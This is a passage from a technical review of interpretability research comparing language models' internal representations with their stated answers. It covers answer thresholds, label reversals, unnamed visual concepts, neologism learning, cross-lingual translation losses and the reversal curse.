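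Part of this relation is arithmetic, because a model whose margins all lie on one side of zero must score 50% on a balanced test. The informative part is that rewording the prompt changed the offset much more than the ranking. The standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points to 2.2 once each prompt had its own threshold. The evidence from Phi-3.5-mini is less clear than Villuri and colleagues suggest. Its accuracy ranged from 87% to 92% and its margin AUC only from 0.954 to 0.968, but AUC changes slowly near 1. If the margins follow bell curves, those AUCs correspond to best possible accuracies of about 88% and 90%, so differences in ranking could explain nearly half of the variation.

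An offset also affects some questions more than others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a model's answers to pairs of oppositely framed questions about the same story. The framing makes a large difference where the model is close to undecided and almost none where it leans strongly one way, as a constant shift in the margin would.

The offset disappears in the larger Qwen3 models on the logic task, and so does most of the probe's advantage.

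| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Answer margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Restricted choice (% correct) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Restricted choice, fitted threshold (% correct) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Free generation (% correct) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |

The probe's lead over the margin falls from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion, and the last two are barely distinguishable from zero. Even with a small lead, the probe can be right on some prompts that the model gets wrong. Qwen3-4B got 82 of the 1,200 prompts wrong in free generation, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it was wrong on about 30 prompts that the model got right.

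In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy drops in free generation because 113 replies contain no YES or NO, not because the threshold is misplaced. The model is right in 93.7% of its other replies. Restricting it to the two words gives 94.3% accuracy without a fitted threshold. Villuri and colleagues present the fitted threshold as a repair for this model because it brings accuracy to 94.2%, but the whole gain comes from making the model choose one of the two words.

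They conclude that small models have this offset and that larger scale removes it. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the base version of Qwen3-4B had none. On other tasks, however, larger models do have misplaced thresholds. In Laubrock's study, models of 4 to 12 billion parameters gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

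Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They computed the right answers from what each tool does. They could locate the threshold well in 21 models, 18 of which answered Yes too rarely. Size alone doesn't determine the direction of the error, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model erred in opposite directions.

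They also asked the question in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that merely prefers the word "No" will then seem too willing to use the tool. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B behaved this way. The other twelve models tested were reluctant to approve the action under either wording. An offset can therefore reflect a preference for a word or for the decision that word expresses, and telling them apart requires more than one wording of the question.

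The threshold was also a smaller part of the problem on a second task, which Villuri and colleagues designed so that plausibility would give no clue to the answer. An ant makes a few moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a given end position is right. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other problems, and a probe that saw only the position was at chance. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. For paths of two or three moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.704 for the probe. Assuming bell-shaped score distributions, a perfect threshold would raise the model's accuracy only to about 56%, while the probe's ranking would allow about 65%. On longer paths both AUCs were below 0.6, so neither a better threshold nor the probe could recover much.

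### When the labels are the wrong way round

In the other 30 of the 120 combinations, the labels were arbitrary letters. The model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so a foil outranked a true conclusion in 97% of pairs. The same model ranks the conclusions almost perfectly with YES and NO, so it can judge them, but here its verdict reached the scores attached to the wrong letter.

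Moving the threshold can't fix this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. When nearly all the foils score above nearly all the true conclusions, the best cutoff lies beyond both groups and gives the same answer every time. As expected, accuracy with a fitted threshold was about 50%. Swapping the two letters would raise the AUC to 0.97, but the median method can't show that they need swapping, because half the answers will be "A" either way. A few labelled examples would be enough to show it.

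Villuri and colleagues call this a failure to ground the symbols and don't explain it further. The letter "A" may appear with the affirmative option more often in ordinary text. The effect also depends on the order of the options, which suggests that position bias plays a part.

Reversed rankings also occur with ordinary words. Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base version of Apertus 1.5, a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly. The model's margin ranked them in reverse, with an AUC of about 0.27, and it almost always answered "False". A probe trained on statements without "not" also ranked the negated ones in reverse. This suggests that the base model ignored the negation and attached the word "True" to an intermediate result, whether the city and the country belong together,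 rather than to the wrong verdict. Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the margin put all the statements in the right order.

A reversed ranking doesn't always mean that the model has the right answer. On newspaper texts, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B rated human writing as more AI-like than AI writing, with an AUC of about 0.18. Probes separated the two well, but a classifier that only counted words did equally well. The clues were in the text, and Qwen3-8B may just have a wrong idea of what AI writing looks like. On chat messages, long words and nouns pushed most of the assistant models towards "AI", but the AI messages used more verbs. The experiment with letters is more convincing because the same model ranks the same conclusions correctly when given other labels.

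### Causal questions

Some gaps between probes and yes-or-no answers are not threshold errors, although they look like them at first. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 causal questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe gave the right answer at least 96.9% of the time. The models answered correctly 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

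Ding and Zhang don't give an AUC for the answer margin, but the share of Yes answers helps distinguish a misplaced threshold from an uninformative margin. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B always said Yes, as expected with a large offset. Qwen2.5-7B said Yes 70% of the time, so its threshold lay well inside the range of its margins, yet its accuracy averaged only 51% over the two kinds of question. If its margin had ranked the questions as well as Qwen3-0.6B's did on the logic task, its accuracy would have been about 75% with the same share of Yes answers. This suggests that Qwen2.5-7B's margin itself contains little information about the answer.

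It's also uncertain whether the probe found a causal judgment. Ding and Zhang concede that its labels partly coincide with the format of the question. They also built stricter items, with six kinds of evidence, to separate causes from correlations. On these items, which had the best controls, the probe and the models' own answers were always right for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, so there was no gap between them.

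Their evidence that only the yes-or-no format is at fault has a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-7B picked the right arrow 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between two labelled A and B. But the right arrow was always A, so the result doesn't separate causal judgment from a preference for the first option. The right answer in the matching yes-or-no test was always Yes, so the test measured only how often the model said Yes. Example solutions raised the share of Yes answers from 11.3% to 78.7%, but they may have improved the model's reasoning or only moved its threshold.

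In another experiment, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly and replaced the last token's hidden state with one from a question it had answered correctly. This corrected 57.1% of the answers, compared with 31.0% for a randomly chosen state. But they replaced the state after the final layer, and the output head computes the answer from that state alone. The model was therefore giving the other question's answer, so the experiment can't show what information the model held about the original question.

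### Knowing that a problem has no solution

Models often invent an answer to a mathematical problem that has none. This might also be a threshold error, in which a model detects that something is missing but the signal is too weak to stop it from answering. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied seven models of 4 to 31 billion parameters on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing information or adding a contradiction. They trained two probes on hidden states from the models' written solutions. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable.

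The first probe had AUCs from 0.655 to 0.872, and the second from 0.831 to 0.937. The cosine similarity between their weights ranged from 0.255 to 0.647. Xiros and colleagues conclude from this that models represent knowing and stating separately. When told in the prompt that the problem was probably unsolvable, the models declined to answer far more often, mostly on problems that really were unsolvable. Only the verbalization probe's prediction changed in 27% to 55% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's in 8% to 13%.

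A moved threshold would produce this pattern. If unsolvable problems already score higher on some internal scale, lowering the threshold for declining will affect them first. But the difference between the two probes comes partly from how they were trained. Xiros and colleagues trained both on hidden states from all the prompts together. A problem's solvability is the same under every prompt, so training pushed the knowledge probe to ignore the prompt. The verbalization probe had to track what the model wrote, which did change with the prompt. That probe could also pick up the model's conclusion from text the model had already written.

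Adding the probes' directions to the hidden states gives more direct evidence. In Qwen3-4B, this made the model decline more often, but at high strength it also declined 60% to 80% of the solvable problems, up from 1%. Most of this side effect disappeared when Xiros and colleagues intervened only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem. In a Llama and a Gemma model, the same intervention changed the probes' readings but not the answers, so there is no evidence yet that the directions influence what those two models say.

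### More than two possible answers

The threshold account extends to any fixed list of answers. With k labels, each can have its own constant advantage b, and the repair is to choose the label with the largest value of

logit(label) − b(label)

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favored some labels when they had it sort texts into fourteen equally common topics. It chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and the rate at which it chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label's name is on the web. Rescaling by the probabilities the model gives each label when the input is "N/A" amounts to subtracting a constant from each label's logit. Only differences between the constants matter, so with k labels there are k − 1 numbers to fit, or one for YES and NO and thirteen for the fourteen topics.

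Constants like these may also contribute to counting errors. Garcia's retrained digit rows can both read the count better and shift each digit's score by a constant. Fitting only eight constants would show how much of the accuracy gain comes from adjusting thresholds.

When each question has its own list of answers, there are no fixed labels to calibrate, and another problem appears. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a model divides its probability among different ways of saying the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", though only one of them may be on the list. Suppose a model gives "puddle" a probability of 0.20, "whirlpool bath" 0.15 and "hot tub" 0.10, and only the first two are options. "Puddle" wins, although "whirlpool bath" and "hot tub" mean the same thing and total 0.25. The paper proposes adjusting each option's score for how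 likely the model finds that option in the same kind of text without the question.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) limits when this explanation can apply. Competition can't change the result if all the strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. In the example, the gap is 0.05 and the other strings have 0.65, so competition could change the result. If the options had 0.70 and 0.25, the gap would be 0.45 and the other strings would have at most 0.05, so it could not.

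Without a list, the right answer has to outscore the rest of the vocabulary. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, counted how often the right answer to a factual question was among the highest-scoring first tokens. For LLaMA3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, they report 17.2% for the top token and 57.9% for the top five. Their breakdown by how well known the subject is gives lower top-five figures, with 48.3% for the best-known subjects and less for the others.

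Both figures are inflated because a token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive letters with the answer. By that rule, "the" is correct for "Netherlands". When any of a hundred tokens can match, the model is scored as correct 90.5% of the time on the best-known subjects, which is weak evidence of what it knows.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is closer to a test of thresholds. Their prompt allowed the model to say "unsure", and more than half of LLaMA3-8B's replies to the DBpedia questions were unsure, empty or otherwise uninformative. They blocked those replies, took the best remaining token and let the model continue from it. On the best-known subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for LLaMA3-8B, from 11.2% to 23.0% for LLaMA3-70B, and from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B. "Unsure" works here like another label with its own advantage. The gains are far smaller than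 the figures for the top five tokens would suggest, and they don't account for the wrong answers the model gives where it would otherwise have declined.

### Answers in the model's own words

When a model writes whole sentences, there is no single margin to measure, and a probe's success is harder to interpret. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict which ones were right. They compared the probes with a classifier that saw only ten visible features of the text, such as length, format and completeness. For Qwen3-4B, with two other language models judging correctness, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probes 0.818. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can recognize from the text alone.

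The marking method also mattered. Keyword marking counted 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while the judges accepted 5.5% under the strict standard. Keyword marks depend partly on an answer's length and wording, which a probe can detect in the hidden states without any information about whether the answer is true. With keyword marks, the probes and the visible features performed almost equally well, at 0.856 and 0.870.

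The hidden states may still have contained a judgment of correctness, but this design can't detect one when the text already indicates the result. This is less of a problem for the factual questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, because their answers are mostly short names and leave little room for fragments.

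## When there is no word for what the model represents

In the experiments so far, the right answer was always something the vocabulary could express, such as a digit, a name or YES. Models also represent things that have no name, such as the exact outline of a scribble. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing names explain many failures of vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. A separate network turns each patch of an image into a vector, and the language model processes those vectors alongside the text. According to the paper, the model compares two pictures mainly by putting their contents into words, so it does badly when the contents have no name, even if its hidden states hold enough detail for the comparison.

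### Matching parts, shapes and faces

Each question shows two images. The label REF marks a point in the first, and the letters A to D mark four points in the second. The model has to pick the lettered point that corresponds to REF. For example, if REF is on the pedal of one bicycle, the right answer is the letter on the other bicycle's pedal. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The photographs come from SPair-71k, a dataset that marks the same points on every object of a given kind. Shahgir and colleagues sorted these points by hand into those with well-known names, such as a pedal or a seat, and those without, such as the place where two particular tubes of a bicycle frame meet. This gave 11,362 questions about named parts and 11,792 about unnamed ones.

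They also built two artificial versions of the task, in which nothing is hidden from view and every item is the same size. One compares familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, with scribbles that a program draws by running a smooth curve through random points. The other compares celebrities the model can identify with AI-generated faces of people who don't exist.

The model answered each question in two ways. For a direct answer, the researchers began its reply with "The correct answer is (", so the next token had to be the letter. For an answer with reasoning, they asked it to think step by step, and another language model extracted the letter of its final answer.

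In place of a trained probe, they compared hidden states directly. They took the states over a small square around each marked point, which usually covers several image patches. If r_i are the states around REF and c_j those around a candidate, the candidate's score is

S = Σ_i max_j sim(r_i, c_j)

where sim measures how similar two states are. Each state around REF is matched with the most similar one around the candidate, and the similarities are added up. The candidate with the highest score is the answer. The researchers did this at every layer and reported the best one.

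| Model and material | Direct answer | With reasoning | Hidden states | Gap to better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-8B, named parts | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3VL-8B, unnamed parts | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3VL-8B, familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3VL-8B, unfamiliar shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B, recognised faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
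| Qwen3VL-8B, unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3VL-2B, familiar shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3VL-2B, unfamiliar shapes | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 | 45.2 |

This method avoids the problem of unequal training because it involves no training on the task. Only the choice of layer depends on the right answers, and with thousands of questions that can't inflate the score much. The method does have another advantage over the model, because the researchers specify which patches to compare, while the model has to find the five labels in the images itself. That advantage is the same for named and unnamed parts, so the difference between the two gaps is better evidence than the size of either gap.

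In all three Qwen3VL models and most of the others, the gap is larger for object parts without a name than for those with one. The exceptions are InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, whose direct answers are close to guessing. For faces, the difference in Qwen3VL-8B is less than one point.

The result for object parts also depends on letting the model reason in writing, since in several of these models a name helps mainly when the model can write it down. With direct answers only, Qwen3VL-2B has a larger gap for named parts (32.1 points) than for unnamed ones (27.8), and the gaps in the two larger InternVL3.5 models differ by less than a point. Qwen3VL-8B still has a larger gap for unnamed parts (21.3 points) than for named ones (14.8).

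### The answer has a word, but the shape does not

The final answer in this task is a letter from A to D, and the model can write any of the four. To choose the right one, it has to recognise a particular scribble or joint in both pictures, and there is no word for that feature. The missing word therefore matters only if the model needs it to work out the letter.

The information is also lost at a different place than in Garcia's counting experiments. Garcia found that the final state at the end of the prompt held the count and that the digit rows decoded it poorly. Shahgir and colleagues compare states at the image positions, which the output head never receives. Their method, rather than the model, also makes the comparison, by computing which candidate is most similar to REF. The results show that the model holds the information needed to answer, but not that it has worked out "C" and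 failed to output it.

Shahgir and colleagues applied the logit lens to the model's internal states at the image patches to find out whether names appear there. For one patch of a star in Gemma3-12B, the lens shows unrelated words such as "and" up to about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and from about layer 34 "star". Later it shows "five", presumably for the star's five points. For a patch of a scribble, it shows "legs". The lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it would show some word for a scribble whether or not the model used one. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a newer tool of the same kind, is also limited to single tokens.

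They then measured how different the words for two shapes are. If A and B are the sets of top tokens over each shape, the Jaccard distance is

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, {star, five, polygon} and {circle, round, polygon} share one of five tokens, so D is 0.8. Two scribbles that yield {line, legs} and {line, legs, black} share two of three, so D is 0.33. Familiar shapes had higher distances than scribbles in both models tested. However, the difference already appears at layer 4, long before the lens shows any meaningful words in Gemma3-12B, so part of it must arise because a star and a circle look less alike than two scribbles do.

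The same problem affects the whole comparison between familiar and unfamiliar shapes. Scribbles have no names, but they are also harder to tell apart than stars, and answers read from the hidden states are less accurate for them too. Separating the two causes requires keeping the shapes the same while changing their names.

### Why reasoning in words can hurt

Step-by-step reasoning usually helps language models, but it lowered Qwen3VL-8B's accuracy on unfamiliar shapes from 57.1% to 37.7%. Errors by the other model, which extracted the answer letter, can't explain the drop, because the same procedure gave 99.9% accuracy on familiar shapes.

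A description loses detail that a direct comparison could use. Suppose a description always fits the right candidate, and the model picks at random among the k candidates it fits. The model's accuracy is then 1/k. "Star" fits only one candidate, so the model is always right. If "a tangled mass with a pointed top" fits two of the four scribbles, accuracy is 50%, which is lower than the accuracy of the direct answers. An accuracy of 37.7% corresponds to descriptions that fit between two and three candidates.

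The descriptions can also be false. Qwen3VL-2B described one scribble as having a "roof-like" top, reported the same feature only in candidate B, and wrongly chose B. In a question about a car, it described two different points as being on "the top of the rear window", although one was at the bottom, and then picked one of them. Every later token in the reply depends on the false description, and the model may rely on it instead of the image.

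Reasoning lowered Qwen3VL-4B's score on unfamiliar shapes by 8.4 points, but it changed the scores of the Gemma and InternVL models by less than three points. Most of those models were not far above chance without reasoning, so their scores had little room to fall.

A test with paintings gave a similar result. Qwen3VL-8B had to find the painting in the same style as a reference, meaning one by the same artist. Reasoning barely changed its accuracy when it could identify the artists (72.0% to 73.0%), but lowered it when it couldn't (47.8% to 37.2%). For recognised artists, comparing hidden states scored 68.2%, no better than the model's own reasoning, perhaps because style is spread over the whole picture and a patch-by-patch comparison misses it.

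### Invented names and practice at comparing

Shahgir and colleagues next taught Qwen3VL-2B and Gemma3-4B names for the scribbles. They fine-tuned the models on questions about single images containing at most two shapes, such as "What is this shape called?" and "Is this a cup?" They kept this training different from the test so that the models would not practise comparing two images. They tried three sets of names: ordinary nouns such as "brick", people's names such as "John", and random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The table gives the accuracy of direct answers on the matching task.

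| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People's names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0 | 50.5 |

All three sets of names helped, even the meaningless strings. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the shapes themselves did not change. The three sets rank differently across the models, so names that already mean something have no general advantage.

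Part of the gain may come from sharper hidden states, because a model has to learn to tell ten scribbles apart in order to name them. In Qwen3VL-2B, the comparison of hidden states did become more accurate at every layer after the training, which explains how the model could reach 86.0% when its original states supported only 74.2%. But the trained model also used the names in its written reasoning. It wrote that REF was a stack of bricks and so was D, and answered D.

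In another experiment, they fine-tuned the models on the comparison itself, using 1,000 pairs of images and no names. Qwen3VL-2B then matched 98.7% of new scribbles of the same complexity, more than after training with any set of names. It also improved on mazes, which it had never seen in training, from 28.6% to 90.5% on grids of size 5 and from 24.0% to 62.8% on grids of size 10. Memorised labels for the training shapes would not have helped with the mazes. The logit lens also showed less distinct words for different scribbles than after training on ordinary nouns, although accuracy was higher. Names are therefore sufficient for this task but not necessary.

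Shahgir and colleagues conclude that this training teaches direct visual comparison. The results on photographs fit that conclusion less well. The direct answers of the fine-tuned Qwen3VL-2B improved by 15.7 points on named parts but only 5.7 on unnamed ones, and practice at comparing without words should help at least as much with unnamed parts. Some of the gain may come from learning the format, in which the model has to find REF and four letters in two images and answer immediately. Before the training, the same model got only 54.1% of the familiar shapes right with direct answers, even though it has names for all of them. Learning the format can't explain all of the improvement, because the fine-tuned model also got somewhat better at describing in its own words how two scenes differ. Its average score from an automatic judge rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10.

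### Teaching a fixed model a new word

Unlike fine-tuning, neologism learning adds a name for a concept without changing any of the model's existing weights. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed it in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* because they expect people and machines to divide the world into different concepts. Their example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players and may have followed from a pattern that people have no word for. They accept that a long description might work in place of a new word, but argue that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is with "boat" in "houseboat".

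Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a token to the vocabulary and gave it an embedding, the vector the network receives as input for that token. They then appended "Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer." to ordinary questions. They paired each question with a chosen answer that had some property, such as being one sentence long, and a rejected answer that lacked it. Training adjusted only the new embedding.

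Let g_c be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and g_r the same for the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(β(g_c − g_r)) − log σ(β g_c)

where β is a constant. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable in itself, so training can't succeed just by making the rejected answer less likely.

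To measure success, Hewitt and colleagues compute how much of the distance between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples a prompt covers:

(score with the prompt − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

Normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap. Across seven properties, including flattery and wrong answers, the average gap closed was 92%.

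They then asked the model what the new word meant. Nothing in the training described the word, yet when asked about the one for wrong answers, the model said such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". A model can make up a plausible definition, so Hewitt and colleagues test each one with what they call plug-in evaluation, putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring the effect. Descriptions covered 83% of the distance on average. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, had produced each description by condensing the original model's answers to twelve questions into one instruction.

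A description can pass the test without being accurate, because the test measures its effect on only one property, and different instructions can have the same effect. The description for wrong answers covered 127% of the distance, more than the examples themselves. But its instructions included replying with random words or cutting answers short, which is a cruder way of being wrong than the examples required.

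### Synonyms that work only for machines

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of their new word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". The prompt "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to one sentence. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never seen the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models.

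Some of the effect could come from the odd request itself, whatever word it contains. The one check on this used "record", which Gemma also gave as a synonym for the same new word. Asking for a "record answer" had no effect on length, so the word "lack" does contribute something, though people might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out.

Hewitt and colleagues began each new word's embedding as a copy of an existing word's, and some of Gemma's other synonyms seem to describe that existing word. The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new word for answers that often contain "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms probably reflect what was left of the old meaning. Asking for a "lone answer" covered 1% of the distance.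 Over the seven properties, the most common synonym covered only 25% of the distance on average.

Larger models can have the same trouble. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained new words in three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, starting each word from the embedding of "thing". One of the words stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. When asked for its meaning 90 times, Qwen3.6-27B answered "imbalance" 24 times and "risky" or "careless" seven times. Gemma-4-31B's most common answer was "understand". OLMo-3.1-32B answered "entity" or "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of "thing".

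Descriptions of what a model represents are more useful when there is a way to check them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences under an instruction to love a certain animal. They then trained 128 vectors, used in place of an instruction, to make those numbers more probable, and asked the model to put the vectors into words. It often gave a generic answer, such as that it was a helpful assistant. But when they built each description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predicted the numbers, 18 of the 20 final descriptions named the animal.

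English already has words for nearly everything in these experiments, which makes the descriptions easy to check. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing a nameless concept with one they defined by measurement, an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time when prompted with a new word trained for the purpose, and 28.1% of the time when given five examples instead. A new word can therefore make a model act on a concept that is hard to put into words.

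### Understanding a word without being able to say it

Neologism learning, as Hewitt and colleagues use it, can't give the model a new word to use in its answers. They train an input embedding for the word but don't add a row for it to the output head, so the model can follow the word but can't write it.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) did allow Mistral 7B to write its new words. When they asked it about a word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes made up other words, such as "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, which had never appeared in an answer during training.

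Africa and Holmes also gave each word an output row and trained it with several kinds of question. Some asked whether a text showed the property, and others asked the model to name what the text showed. On new texts, the models recognised reckless advice about sports or money at least 93% of the time. They produced the right word 69% to 100% of the time in Qwen and OLMo, and 44% to 65% in Gemma. In a pilot study on smaller models, words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer" failed as names in 11 of 12 cases, so a model can't necessarily use a word that changes its answers to report what it sees.

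### Answers lost between languages

A model can also represent its answer as a word in the wrong language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, and applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. When the final translation was wrong, an earlier layer often showed the right concept in a third language. Such cases accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. When Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi, the share was 91.1%.

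The intermediate language was English in only 48.5% of the correct cases for Llama and 30.7% for Aya. In most of the other correct cases, it was another language with plenty of text on the web.

The measure favors the earlier layers. It counts them as correct if any of them shows a listed translation in any language except the source, while the final output has to match the list for one language. If the model outputs a correct Marathi word that is missing from the list, the measure would count the answer as lost between the earlier layers and the output. The shares are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, but this bias alone would hardly explain why they are so much higher for languages with little training text.

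In this case, the intermediate content has a word, often an English one, but the last step is difficult. This is almost the reverse of the unnamed shapes, where the model has no word for the intermediate content but can easily write the final letter. The target word exists, and the model can spell it out from tokens it already has, but it may not have learned the word or may lack a reliable way to retrieve it.

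*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that Llama-3.2-3B could produce many of the words it failed to give as answers. The model was prompted with 2,862 facts in six languages, such as the main religion of Thailand, and completed 21.3% of the prompts correctly. When it was given the English answers and asked to translate them, it was right 56.1% of the time.

They then averaged the hidden state at the last position over translation prompts, subtracted the same average for factual prompts, and added the difference to the state at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. When the right English answer had appeared inside the model, the final answer was now correct 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%. One vector, the same for every language, can't contain the missing words, so the model must already have had them. Bafna and colleagues can't draw this conclusion,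 because they already ask the model for a translation. A model that fails to give the Marathi word even then may never have learned it. The word would be rare in training text, and its output rows would have been trained as little as Garcia's digit rows were on counts.

Llama-3.2-3B fails more often at retrieving a fact than at translating it. The correct English answer appeared inside the model in only 21.7% of its errors. In the other 78.3%, the model never retrieved the fact, so better translation could not have helped.

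The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English, since it reads every state through an output head trained mostly on English text. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoid this by copying hidden states from prompts that a model handles well into prompts that it handles badly. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, a state copied at layer 16 switched the output to English, whether it came from the same sentence or another one. From layer 17 on, the copied state also carried content. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, copying the state at layer 17 raised accuracy from 10% to 71%, while copying it at layer 16 gave 22%, which is about chance. The choice between other languages came only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order, which supports the idea that a model forms the content of its answer before it settles on the language.

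On longer tasks, some of the losses come before the final answer. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests arithmetic word problems in many languages and checks each step of the solutions. It finds that when a language has one standard deviation more training text, the odds of success are 1.4 times as high for reading the numbers correctly, 1.6 times for intermediate results and 2.2 times for the final answer. If the only problem were expressing a finished answer in the target language, the first two figures would be close to 1.

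For the strongest models of 2025, an answer that disappears in another language may only have become less certain. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each question ten times in the language of its source and in others. Pooling the replies would make a wrong answer clearer if a model had settled on one in Hebrew, but would bring the replies closer to the source-language answer if they were scattered around the right one. They estimate that the replies were scattered in this way for 90% to 95% of the questions, and pooling and similar methods raised the models' scores by up to 12 points. This works only when the right answer turns up often enough among the replies, so it would not help with an answer that a model never produces, like "Volvo Buses" in the study by Gekhman and colleagues.

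## Why a model can go from a name to a description but not back

Whether a model can state a fact may also depend on which half of the fact the question supplies. *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. A model that learns from sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B, a failure the paper named the reversal curse.

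### Thirty invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used invented facts because well-known ones appear online in both orders. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Thirty facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always put the description first, introducing the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" before naming him as Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact came in 30 phrasings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all three sets, then asked it about the first two in new wordings.

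| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the answer had to match word for word, which is harder for a description than for a name.

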